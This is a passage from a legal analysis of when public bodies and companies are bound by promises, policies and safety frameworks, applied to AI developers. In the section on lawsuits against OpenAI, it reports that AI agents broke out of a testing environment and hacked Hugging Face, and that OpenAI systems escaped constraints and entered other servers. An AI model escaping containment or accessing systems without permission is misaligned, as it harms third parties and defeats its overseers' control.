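The company might first object that the FDA rewrote its guidance without public comment. That objection would probably fail, because an agency can generally revise guidance as freely as it issued it. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency does not have to go through notice and comment to replace one interpretation of a regulation with another.

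The change-in-position doctrine would probably not help much either. A draft is only a proposal, and "usually" leaves room for exceptions, so a court following *Wages* might find that the FDA had no settled position to change. The company's case would be much stronger if the FDA had spent ten years approving similar drugs based on six-month trials. The FDA would then have to admit the change, explain its concern about addiction, and consider companies already partway through a trial. If it didn't, a court could order it to reconsider the application. The FDA could still refuse, and the company would not get its $20 million back.

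Estoppel would not help the company, because the FDA may approve a drug only if the evidence shows it is safe and effective, and a draft document cannot change that requirement.

Fair notice would probably not help the company challenge the refusal, because the FDA is not punishing anyone by refusing. It would matter if the FDA tried to fine the company for running too short a trial. The company could reply that it had no way of knowing about the longer requirement when it ran the trial. It could not use that defense for a trial it started after the FDA announced the change.

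The company could have protected itself better by asking the FDA to agree in writing to the trial's design before the trial began. Under a process Congress created for drugs, the FDA generally cannot change such an agreement once testing starts unless the company consents. But the FDA can change it without consent if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, and new evidence of addiction might well qualify.

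## Promises and policy statements in English and Canadian courts

English courts sometimes make a public body keep its promise, and they expect officials to follow their own published policies. In the United States, estoppel against the government almost never succeeds. Canadian courts do less than English courts to enforce promises, but an Ontario court struck down a policy statement for penny-stock dealers, giving much the same reasons that the D.C. Circuit later gave in the EPA monitoring case.

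### The promise of a home for life

A road accident in 1971 left Pamela Coughlan severely disabled. In 1993 her local health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House in Exeter. It assured them that this would be their "home for life", according to Legal Action Group's case digest, *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*. Five years later the authority decided to close Mardon House because it had become too expensive to run. Coughlan challenged the decision, paying for the case mainly with the £70,000 in damages from her accident, The Independent reported.

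English judges traditionally overturned the substance of an official decision only if no reasonable authority could have made it. The health authority had known about its promise and weighed it against the cost of keeping the home open, so it might well have passed that test. In July 1999 the Court of Appeal applied a stricter test, deciding for itself whether breaking the promise was so unfair that it was an abuse of power, and ruled for Coughlan. The authority had made the promise to only a few people, about something very important to them, and keeping it would mainly cost money. The authority had also not offered Coughlan an equivalent home.

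Lord Woolf described three kinds of legitimate expectation in that case, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in 2019:

- Sometimes the authority only has to bear its earlier policy in mind before changing course, and may give it whatever weight it reasonably thinks right. Courts had taken this approach when the government changed its policy on releasing prisoners early.
- A promise or practice may lead people to expect a procedure, such as consultation before a decision. The court will insist on the procedure unless there is an overriding reason to drop it, and the court judges whether the reason is good enough.
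- A lawful promise may lead people to expect a substantive benefit, such as a home. The court then weighs fairness to them against the authority's reason for changing course.

The last kind was controversial because a judge who enforces a promised benefit may be deciding how an authority spends its budget. English judges had called the idea a "heresy" only a few years earlier, according to *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law*, a lecture by the Court of Appeal judge Singh (2026). Singh answers that courts in these cases are holding each public body to a standard it chose for itself, rather than one the courts invented.

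Canadian courts have not gone this far. In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a legitimate expectation can entitle someone to a fairer procedure but not to a particular result. A Canadian in Coughlan's position could have demanded a proper hearing before the closure, but the promise alone would not have kept the home open.

### When a promise binds

The promise must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", under a test from a 1990 tax case. The person relying on the promise has to prove that it meets this standard. The FDA's heavily qualified vaping guidance would probably have failed. Officials in England, as in the United States, can therefore avoid making a binding promise by qualifying what they say.

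In rare cases, a court will hold a public authority to its past practice even without a promise. In a 1996 case, Unilever had claimed tax relief late for more than twenty years, and the tax authority had always allowed it. The Court of Appeal would not let the authority suddenly enforce the deadline, even though it had never promised to overlook it. Singh calls the circumstances "extreme, arguably unique".

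Reliance strengthens a claim to a legitimate expectation but is probably not essential, whereas estoppel requires it. Lord Kerr, who wrote the main judgment in the 2019 case, thought that good administration would suffer if authorities could break promises "at whim" whenever nobody could prove a tangible loss. He did not have to settle the point to decide the case.

Once a claimant has proved a clear promise, the authority must justify breaking it. Lord Justice Laws set out the test in *Nadarajah* (2005), and the Supreme Court has since approved it. The authority may break the promise if the law requires it to, or if doing so is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public aim. The court itself decides what is proportionate. Laws thought that breaking a promise to an individual or a small group would be harder to justify, especially if they had relied on it. Breaking a promise is easier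 to justify if the government's reasons involve broad questions of national policy, which he called "macro-political".

The 2019 case arose from the murder of Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, by loyalist paramilitaries in 1989. There was strong evidence that agents of the state had helped them. In 2004 the British government promised a public inquiry. In 2011 a new government commissioned a review of the documents instead, without oral hearings, because it feared that an inquiry would be long and expensive. One of its most senior civil servants, Jeremy Heywood, had asked in an email whether the prime minister seriously thought it right "to renege on the previous Government's clear commitment".

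Finucane's widow, Geraldine, proved that the promise was clear, but the Supreme Court still let the government break it. Kerr reasoned that a promise will be difficult to enforce where political issues overtake it and ministers change course in good faith on genuine policy grounds. She had argued that the process was a sham, but the court found no adequate evidence of this. The court did declare, on separate human rights grounds, that the state had not properly investigated the killing, and in 2024 another government announced a public inquiry.

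The promise in Coughlan concerned eight people and one building, whereas the government's handling of past killings in Northern Ireland was a national political question. The distinction is reasonable, because voters should be able to change national policy by changing the government. But as a result, courts protect promises least when they concern the most important public matters.

### The duty to follow a published policy

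A public body may also have to follow its policy when the person affected never knew the policy existed. In February 2012 a student from India named Mandalia applied to extend his visa so that he could study accountancy. He had to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement showed more than twice that amount throughout, but it covered only 22 days. The UK Border Agency refused the application without asking for the missing statements.

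The agency had instructed its caseworkers to ask for missing evidence if an application would otherwise succeed, and one of its examples was a bank statement missing from a series. Caseworkers were supposed to give applicants the benefit of the doubt about whether the evidence existed. Mandalia learned of this instruction only after losing his first appeal. The government's representative at that hearing should have told the tribunal about it but did not.

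Since Mandalia had not known about the instruction, he could hardly have expected the agency to follow it. Wilson (2015), in *Mandalia (Appellant) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (Respondent)*, therefore based Mandalia's right on the separate principle that public bodies should deal "straightforwardly and consistently" with people. A decision-maker must follow a published policy unless there are good reasons not to.

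The government did not claim to have a good reason. It argued that a statement could be missing from a series only if the applicant had sent the statements at both ends. The Supreme Court rejected this reading and confirmed that judges decide for themselves what a policy means, so an agency cannot escape its policy by adopting a convenient interpretation, even a reasonable one. Mandalia won a fresh decision on his application, but no guarantee of a visa.

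If American officials always follow a guidance document, a challenger can use this as evidence that it is really an unlawful rule. English officials, by contrast, are supposed to follow their policies, and their decisions can be challenged if they ignore a policy without good reason or apply it so rigidly that they will not consider an exception. An official who follows the policy but listens to people who say their case is different should be safe under both systems.

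The duty lasts only while the policy is in force. The agency withdrew its instruction in September 2012 and replaced it with a rule that seemed to give caseworkers much less flexibility. Mandalia could rely on the old version because it was in force when he applied, but people who applied after the change could not. Lord Justice Sedley explained in 2008 that people can expect fair treatment under the current policy and can expect that any change will not unfairly defeat their reliance on it, but they cannot generally expect the policy to stay the same.

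Singh notes that courts have declined to enforce policies about how a public body runs its own affairs rather than how it uses its powers over others. Campaigners lost on this ground when they tried to hold ministers to internal policies on using WhatsApp and private email for government business.

### The secret detention policy

In April 2006 the British press revealed that the government had released more than 1,000 foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. The home secretary lost his job. His successor's department began an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all foreign prisoners after their sentences ended, while it tried to deport them. It followed this policy until September 2008, even though its published policy still presumed that they should go free unless there was a reason to detain them.

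Walumba Lumba, a Congolese man who had served a sentence for wounding, was due for release in June 2006. The department instead detained him for almost 56 months. It also held Kadian Mighty, a Jamaican man, for about two years. Both men sued for unlawful detention. Lord Dyson, who wrote the lead judgment, found "clear evidence" that officials had told caseworkers to "conceal the true reason for detention", as New Law Journal reported.

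The secrecy was unlawful for two main reasons. The department had to follow its published policy unless it had good reasons not to, and it could not use a hidden policy to excuse decisions that contradicted the published one. People facing detention also had a right to know the policy so that they could argue their case. Lumba could have argued that the published presumption of release should apply to him, but this would have been pointless if the official reading his argument was applying a different policy. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was “serious abuse of power”* (2011) took its title from the court's description of the department's conduct.

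The near-blanket ban would have been open to legal challenge even if the department had published it, because officials must be willing to consider exceptions. The court did not require public bodies to publish every policy. According to the Law Gazette's *Damages*, they must publish what an affected person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before a decision. An agency can therefore withhold some operational details, but not the test that someone has to meet.

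This partly answers Judge MacKinnon's worry about regulators with a "secret policy". An English department that kept a secret policy on whom to detain would risk having its decisions declared unlawful. But someone has to discover the policy first, and the one in this case lasted more than two years.

The court held by six votes to three that the government had falsely imprisoned both men. It awarded them £1 each, according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). A majority reasoned that the men had lost nothing because the department could and would have detained them lawfully under the published policy. Three judges would have awarded more. Lumba's claim that the government had held him for an unreasonably long time went back to a lower court.

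The men could claim damages only because false imprisonment is a wrong that anyone can sue over. In English law, a breach of policy does not normally entitle people to compensation, so someone refused a license under a secret policy might win a new decision but no money.

### The Ontario policy for penny-stock dealers

In *Ainsley Financial Corporation v. Ontario Securities Commission* (1994), securities dealers challenged a policy instead of trying to enforce one. The commission, which regulates Ontario's securities markets, was worried about how some dealers sold penny stocks, which are cheap, highly speculative shares, often in small mining companies. It issued a policy statement describing the sales practices it considered appropriate. Among other things, dealers would have had to give potential buyers a written statement of the risks, according to The Northern Miner's *Judge denies OSC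 penny stocks policy*. A group of nine dealers sued, claiming that the commission was deliberately trying to put them out of business.

At the time, the commission could not make binding rules. The provincial cabinet made the regulations, but the commission could act against individual dealers in the public interest. It argued that it was only telling dealers how it planned to use that power. The trial judge ruled against the commission in 1993, and the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed in 1994.

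Justice David Doherty accepted that a regulator may issue guidelines without specific permission from the legislature. But he held that a regulator may not use them to impose mandatory requirements backed by sanctions, which he called "de facto laws disguised as guidelines". He saw no clear line between guidelines and mandatory requirements, and he thought courts should consider the whole document instead of relying on its title or isolated words.

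Several features persuaded him that this policy was mandatory. It read like a regulation, with detailed forms, exemptions, and exceptions to the exemptions. The commission had also decided in advance that these practices were in the public interest, which left a dealer little room to argue that another approach would protect customers just as well. Finally, the commission linked the practices to its power over registration, which a dealer needed to stay in business. A dealer could expect trouble for departing from the policy even if it had broken no existing regulation.

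Detail alone is an unreliable sign that a document is binding, since a regulator can write a very detailed guide that companies are free to ignore. The threat to a dealer's registration seems more important. Judge Randolph later reasoned similarly about EPA, but EPA could have made a binding rule by following the right procedure. The Ontario commission had no such power, so it could not fix the problem by asking for public comments.

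After the trial ruling, the province set up a task force on securities regulation. It then fixed the problem by changing the law so that, from January 1995, the commission could make binding rules. The commission had to publish a draft of each rule and allow at least 90 days for comment, and the responsible minister could reject the rule or send it back. The commission could still issue policies to explain its approach, but they were not supposed to be legislative in nature.

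The commission soon used the new system for mutual funds, publishing a draft rule on sales practices in August 1996 that followed the approach of an industry code. Canadian securities regulatory authorities later revised the draft in response to comments and made restrictions mandatory across the country, with a separate companion policy. The fund industry got a chance to object before its own code became the basis of binding rules. The dealers' victory in *Ainsley* delayed protection for people buying penny stocks, but it led to the commission gaining more power and a fairer way of using that power.

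### Promises by companies and promises to the public

These doctrines apply to public bodies, because they rest on standards of good administration and limits on official power. English courts occasionally extend judicial review to private bodies that perform public functions, as they did in 1987 for a panel that policed company takeovers without any statutory powers. An AI developer deciding when to release its own model is not regulating anyone else, so judicial review is unlikely to extend to it. AI companies' promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks did not create a legitimate expectation enforceable against them in court.

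The doctrines also seldom help people who were not promised anything specific. When Plymouth's council decided to close another nursing home, it concluded that no resident there had been offered a home for life, according to a digest entry under *Regina v North and East Devon Health Authority ex parte Coughlan*. Without such a promise, those residents could not use Coughlan's strongest argument, even if they needed their home as much as she needed hers.

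Suppose a British minister announced that a public laboratory would test every new frontier model before release, and the government later dropped the plan to save money. A member of the public would have a weak case, because the promise was made to the whole country and the government broke it for reasons of national policy. A developer would have a much stronger case if the laboratory had promised in writing to finish testing the developer's model within 30 days, and the developer had planned its release around that date.

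Outsiders can sometimes ask a court to decide whether an authority has read its own policy correctly. Tesco did this when it challenged Dundee council's approval of a rival's supermarket. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court agreed that judges decide what the council's planning policy means, but found that the council had understood the policy correctly.

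## BP's safety statements and claims against companies

Judicial review does not cover an AI developer's safety framework, but investors may still be able to sue a company that misdescribes its safety practices. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and spilled more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was running the operation, had been telling investors about its new safety system for three years. Shareholders sued for fraud, and a federal court in Texas examined each of BP's statements to decide which could support a claim.

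### What BP said about its safety system

BP introduced the system after a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 170. The company appointed an expert panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. In January 2007, the panel reported that BP had neglected process safety, meaning the prevention of major accidents such as explosions and leaks. At a press conference that day, BP's chief executive assured the public that "BP gets it", according to Ellison's first main ruling in the case, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012).

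BP then announced the Operating Management System (OMS), a common set of safety standards and procedures for its businesses worldwide. A committee of executives approved a plan to apply the full system only at sites BP owned and operated. Contractors would keep their own safety systems on their rigs, and BP would compare those systems with OMS and ask the contractors to fix any shortfalls. In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf. One of those rigs was the Deepwater Horizon, which Transocean owned.

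BP's public descriptions left this limit out. Tony Hayward, chief executive since May 2007 and chair of the committee, wrote in February 2009 that OMS worked by "governing how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed". In March 2010, six weeks before the explosion, BP called OMS a "single operating framework for all BP operations" in its annual report.

BP's securities lost 48% of their value between the explosion and the end of May.

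### Which statements the court let through

To recover losses under US securities law, investors have to prove that a company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that the speaker meant to deceive or was severely reckless, and that the statement caused their loss. Bad management or carelessness alone is not enough. In 2012 Judge Keith Ellison let the case go ahead over twelve statements about BP's progress on the Baker panel's recommendations, its ability to contain a spill and the rate at which oil was escaping. The investors then filed a new complaint that concentrated on OMS. Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, upheld claims over seven of the seventeen disputed statements and dismissed those over the other ten.

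BP's main defense was that its statements were true. It argued that OMS applied to contractors because no contractor's system could fall below BP's standards. Ellison accepted that the design did not ignore contractors, but he thought that claiming a "single" framework for every site was much more impressive than describing a patchwork of supposedly equivalent ones, mostly written by other companies. An investor could reasonably have been misled about BP's riskiest operations.

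Four of the ten dismissed statements were too general to be misleading. One executive had said that OMS would "provide a blueprint for safety", which was accurate even for contractors' rigs. Hayward's early remark that BP had "begun to implement" the system "across all of BP's operations" was dismissed for the same reason, though it differed only slightly from the statements that survived, since it also contains the word "all".

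The other six failed because the investors could not show that anyone responsible for the statement had the required state of mind. BP's sustainability review of April 2010 described OMS in almost the same words as the annual report, as a "single framework for all BP operations to follow". The claim over the annual report survived because Hayward had signed the report and knew about the limit, but nothing tied him to the passage in the review. Andrew Inglis, who ran BP's drilling business, probably knew about the limit too, but he had made only two fairly mild remarks about OMS, two and a half years apart, and Ellison dismissed the claims against him. An AI developer that publishes its framework under the company's name alone would have some of the same protection, unless investors could show which executives approved the text.

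The court also upheld claims based on two statements about how quickly BP had introduced OMS. The 2008 annual report listed the Gulf of Mexico among the sites that had completed the change to OMS. BP's lawyer conceded this was untrue, but BP argued Hayward had made an honest mistake because "site" was company jargon for a whole business unit. Ellison found the explanation plausible but no more convincing than the investors' account.

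At this stage Ellison had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, and he warned that weaknesses in the evidence about Hayward's intentions might later decide the case in Hayward's favor. In December 2013 he refused to let the investors who had relied on BP's safety statements sue as a class because they had no workable way to calculate damages for the whole group, according to Vedder Price's *In re: BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*. They tried again with two groups: a "process safety" group who had bought before the explosion, and a second group who had bought during the spill (Southern District of Texas, 2014).

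Ellison certified only the second group, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The earlier buyers wanted compensation for the fall in price when the danger became real, but some might have bought BP shares even if they had known the true risk. Mintz's *U.S. District Court Holds that Certain Claims by Opt-Out Plaintiffs Are Barred* (2018) reports that the class action settlement covered a much shorter period than the investors had first proposed, and only US-traded shares. In 2018, Ellison ruled that some investors who sued separately had missed a strict time limit.

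The OMS statements were specific enough to get past a motion to dismiss, but the people who bought shares while BP was making those statements got nothing from the class settlement. Claims over a safety framework could end the same way, because it is much easier to show that a company misdescribed its precautions than to show how much less its shares would have been worth if it had described them accurately.

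### Why Cigna's investors lost

The health insurer Cigna bought a Medicare insurer in 2012, which brought it under much heavier regulation. Cigna told investors that it had adopted policies to comply and devoted significant resources to doing so, according to the law firm Dorsey (2019). Its code of ethics stressed the importance of acting lawfully and with integrity. Cigna turned out to have committed serious regulatory violations, and the shareholder Minohor Singh brought a class action.

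The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the dismissal of Singh's case. Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and thought no reasonable investor would rely on such generic statements. According to Simpson Thacher (2019), the court described the passages in the code of ethics as textbook puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to take as fact. Cigna had also emphasized how complicated and changeable the regulations were, and the court treated its statements as tentative, according to Justia's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019).

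An investor could have used a list of rigs to check whether OMS governed every BP site, but had no similar way to check whether Cigna valued integrity. A statement's level of detail matters more than its subject, and companies have won and lost cases about both compliance and safety. The Second Circuit had itself ruled in a 2014 case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar-panel maker, that detailed descriptions of compliance can support a claim, according to Midpage's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action* describes a 2018 case in which another judge in BP's Texas district dismissed a suit over an oil company's statements about meeting safety standards, though she let the investors amend it.

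Even a code of conduct can sometimes support a claim. A New York judge let investors sue the jeweler Signet over what its codes said about sexual harassment, and she held that the Cigna ruling had not changed the law on which statements matter to investors. This account comes from *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, by Pomerantz, a law firm that represents shareholders.

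### "We will" and "we aim to"

Much of a safety framework is about the future, which makes it harder to separate fact from aspiration. To prove that a broken promise was false when the company made it, an investor usually has to show that the company never meant to keep it or that the promise implied something false about the present. Congress has also given public companies a safe harbor for many predictions and plans if they come with meaningful warnings or the investor cannot prove the speaker knew they were false.

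Ellison had to apply this safe harbor to BP's 2007 announcement that OMS "will apply to all operations by the end of 2010". He thought it might protect the forecast about timing. It did not protect what BP implied about the system's scope, because BP had already settled that internally. (The statement failed anyway, since the investors could not tie it to anyone with the required intent.)

These invented sentences show how a court would probably treat some common wordings in an AI developer's framework:

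| Wording | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work." | Puffery, however untrue. |
| "We aim to test our models thoroughly." | Usually too vague, unless investors can prove the company had no such aim. |
| "We will test every frontier model for hacking ability before release." | A promise. Breaking it is not fraud by itself, but making it with no plan to run the tests could be. |
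| "We test every frontier model for hacking ability before anyone uses it." | A statement of present fact, and misleading if the company exempts models that only its staff use. |

In the last example, the company repeats BP's mistake by describing a real safeguard but leaving out the place where the danger may be greatest. The example also suggests that risk reports expose developers to more legal risk than frameworks do, because a risk report describes tests that have already happened.

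The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticized in developers' frameworks is therefore also the safest legally. A company can protect itself further by stating its exceptions. BP could have kept its design and avoided most of the OMS claims by adding a sentence about contractors. That sentence would have helped investors judge the risk, but it would not have made the rig's crew any safer.

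### Carrying out a safety task carelessly

Fraud claims compensate people who bought shares. Someone physically injured by a company would normally sue for negligence instead, and a safety framework could matter to that claim in two ways.

The first is a rule in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. A company that undertakes a service for someone else may be liable to a third person if it should recognize that the service is necessary to protect that person and then performs it without reasonable care. The injured person must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the company had taken over a duty someone else owed them, or that someone relied on the company to do the job.

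Suppose an insurer volunteers to inspect a factory's elevators, and the factory then stops inspecting them itself. If the insurer's inspector carelessly misses a worn cable and the elevator falls, an injured worker may be able to sue the insurer. The worker would have a weaker case if the factory had kept doing its own inspections, because the insurer's visit might then have made no difference.

An AI developer could be in the insurer's position if it told hospitals it would check a model's drug-dose advice before every update. If the hospitals then dropped their own checks and the developer skipped one of its checks, a patient who received the wrong dose would have a plausible claim. A member of the public would find it much harder to base a claim on a published framework. Courts are often reluctant to treat an internal policy as an undertaking to outsiders, and a person who had never heard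 of the framework could hardly have relied on it. She would probably have to show that the developer's careless testing left her in more danger than no testing at all. Section 324A covers only physical harm to people or property, so it would not help an investor, or most companies whose data an AI agent had stolen.

A developer can still owe people ordinary care in how it designs and releases its own products, whether or not it has promised anything.

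### Policies as evidence of reasonable care

A framework can also serve as evidence. A jury in a negligence case has to decide what a reasonable company would have done, and it may look at what the defendant's own rules required and what similar companies do. If a developer skipped a test that its framework called for, the injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury the framework. A developer that had followed its framework would also want the jury to see it.

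Industry practice does not settle the question for either side. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. The Second Circuit still held the tugs liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Matching their competitors may therefore give AI developers little protection, given the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave all their frameworks.

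Companies object that using their safety policies against them punishes them for having policies. A firm that requires three tests and runs two may look worse in court than a firm that requires only one. The first firm's lawyers may advise it to cut its policy to the legal minimum, which would leave everyone less safe.

The Supreme Court of Indiana took this objection seriously in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a puddle in a store. The trial judge had told jurors they could treat Wal-Mart's manual on spills as evidence of what the company itself considered ordinary care. The state supreme court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and it wanted to encourage good practices without turning each one into a legal duty.

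This is a sensible compromise because a jury can learn that a company broke its own rule and still decide that the rule went beyond reasonable care. Companies still have an incentive to write less, but a firm with no policy is also at risk, because the jury can compare it with firms that have one. The objection is also weaker where the law requires a framework, as California's SB 53 now does for large developers.

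### The warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic applied in the filing to list its shares on the Nasdaq. The section on risks runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart published with Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

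Anthropic warns investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes a further warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose most of the board, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

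In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down both the danger and the costs Anthropic is willing to bear for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. A shareholder who later complained that Anthropic had spent too much or too little on safety would have to explain why the filing's warnings were not enough.

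But a warning can itself be misleading if it describes a danger as something that might happen when the company knows it already has. Buyers in a public offering also have an easier case than BP's investors did, because they can generally sue the company over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The claims over six of the BP statements failed on intent. The safe harbor for predictions also does not cover a company's initial public offering.

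On the filing's cover, Anthropic cites its governance structure as evidence of its commitment to safety but does not mention its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would be as liable for anything it tells investors about that policy elsewhere in the filing as it is for its revenue figures. No investor could have a claim over those statements when Anthropic filed, because it could not sell the shares until the registration took effect.

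### Two court cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces claims of a different kind over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. On September 29, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and its affiliated foundation in a San Francisco court. LASST sued in its own name rather than for a class of victims.

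LASST mainly claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants a court order to prevent further hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

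LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, because hacking is illegal whatever a company has promised. The framework could still be useful evidence. LASST has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and a company that sets thresholds for hacking ability can hardly argue that it never considered the danger. LASST may have more trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because the law on autonomous AI refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the computers belonged to Hugging Face. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The case had only just begun in early October.

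A state attorney general does not have to show personal harm. On September 28, the day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary order against OpenAI. The order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request followed a summer lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT was connected to a mass shooting (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

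According to Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Uthmeier cited harm to minors and a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints, hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. He could make those points even if OpenAI had never published a framework. His argument, as Walker and Lotz (2026) summarize it in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, is that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. That is closer to attacking self-regulation than to enforcing it. If Florida instead accused OpenAI of deceiving consumers about a specific safety pledge, the pledge's exact wording would matter much more.

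The court had not ruled when Uthmeier announced the request. To grant it, a judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail. OpenAI's framework offers little guidance on this because it relies on an internal advisory group.

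## The US review of frontier models before release

In the summer of 2026 the US government began reviewing some of the most capable AI models before their developers released them. It calls the review voluntary and has refused to publish the framework that governs it. Judges could read the EPA and OSHA documents when deciding whether they were binding, but anyone challenging the model review has to argue from a presidential order, press reports and the government's treatment of one developer that June.

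### From testing agreements to an executive order

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. Commerce announced more agreements with developers in 2026.

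The White House planned an executive order to extend this arrangement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which developers need government permission in practice though no law requires it.

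President Trump signed a version of the order on June 2. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a classified process to test the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that.

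The drafters anticipated the objection about licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the clause against licensing.

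### The June order to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a license to export a particular item. It has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including inside the United States.

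Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief by a nonprofit suing to see the framework. The company shut off both models for all users. It said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls, and called these flaws minor and common to other models. Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

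The government at first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to undisclosed trusted partners, then lifted the controls completely on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted, at the government's request but without any public order. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 came out more widely on July 9, after the government had worked closely with OpenAI. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

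By the time officials finished the framework, other developers had seen Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon and OpenAI release its models after a short delay.

### What is known about the framework

The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is a seven-page document dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On August 4 the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement.

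Protect Democracy's brief summarizes what journalists learned from people briefed on the meetings. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if the models have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It does not clearly define these terms, and it exempts open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and restrict its employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

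If these reports are accurate, a developer that takes part faces a month's delay, and its own staff lose the use of their best model.

### Whether the framework binds developers

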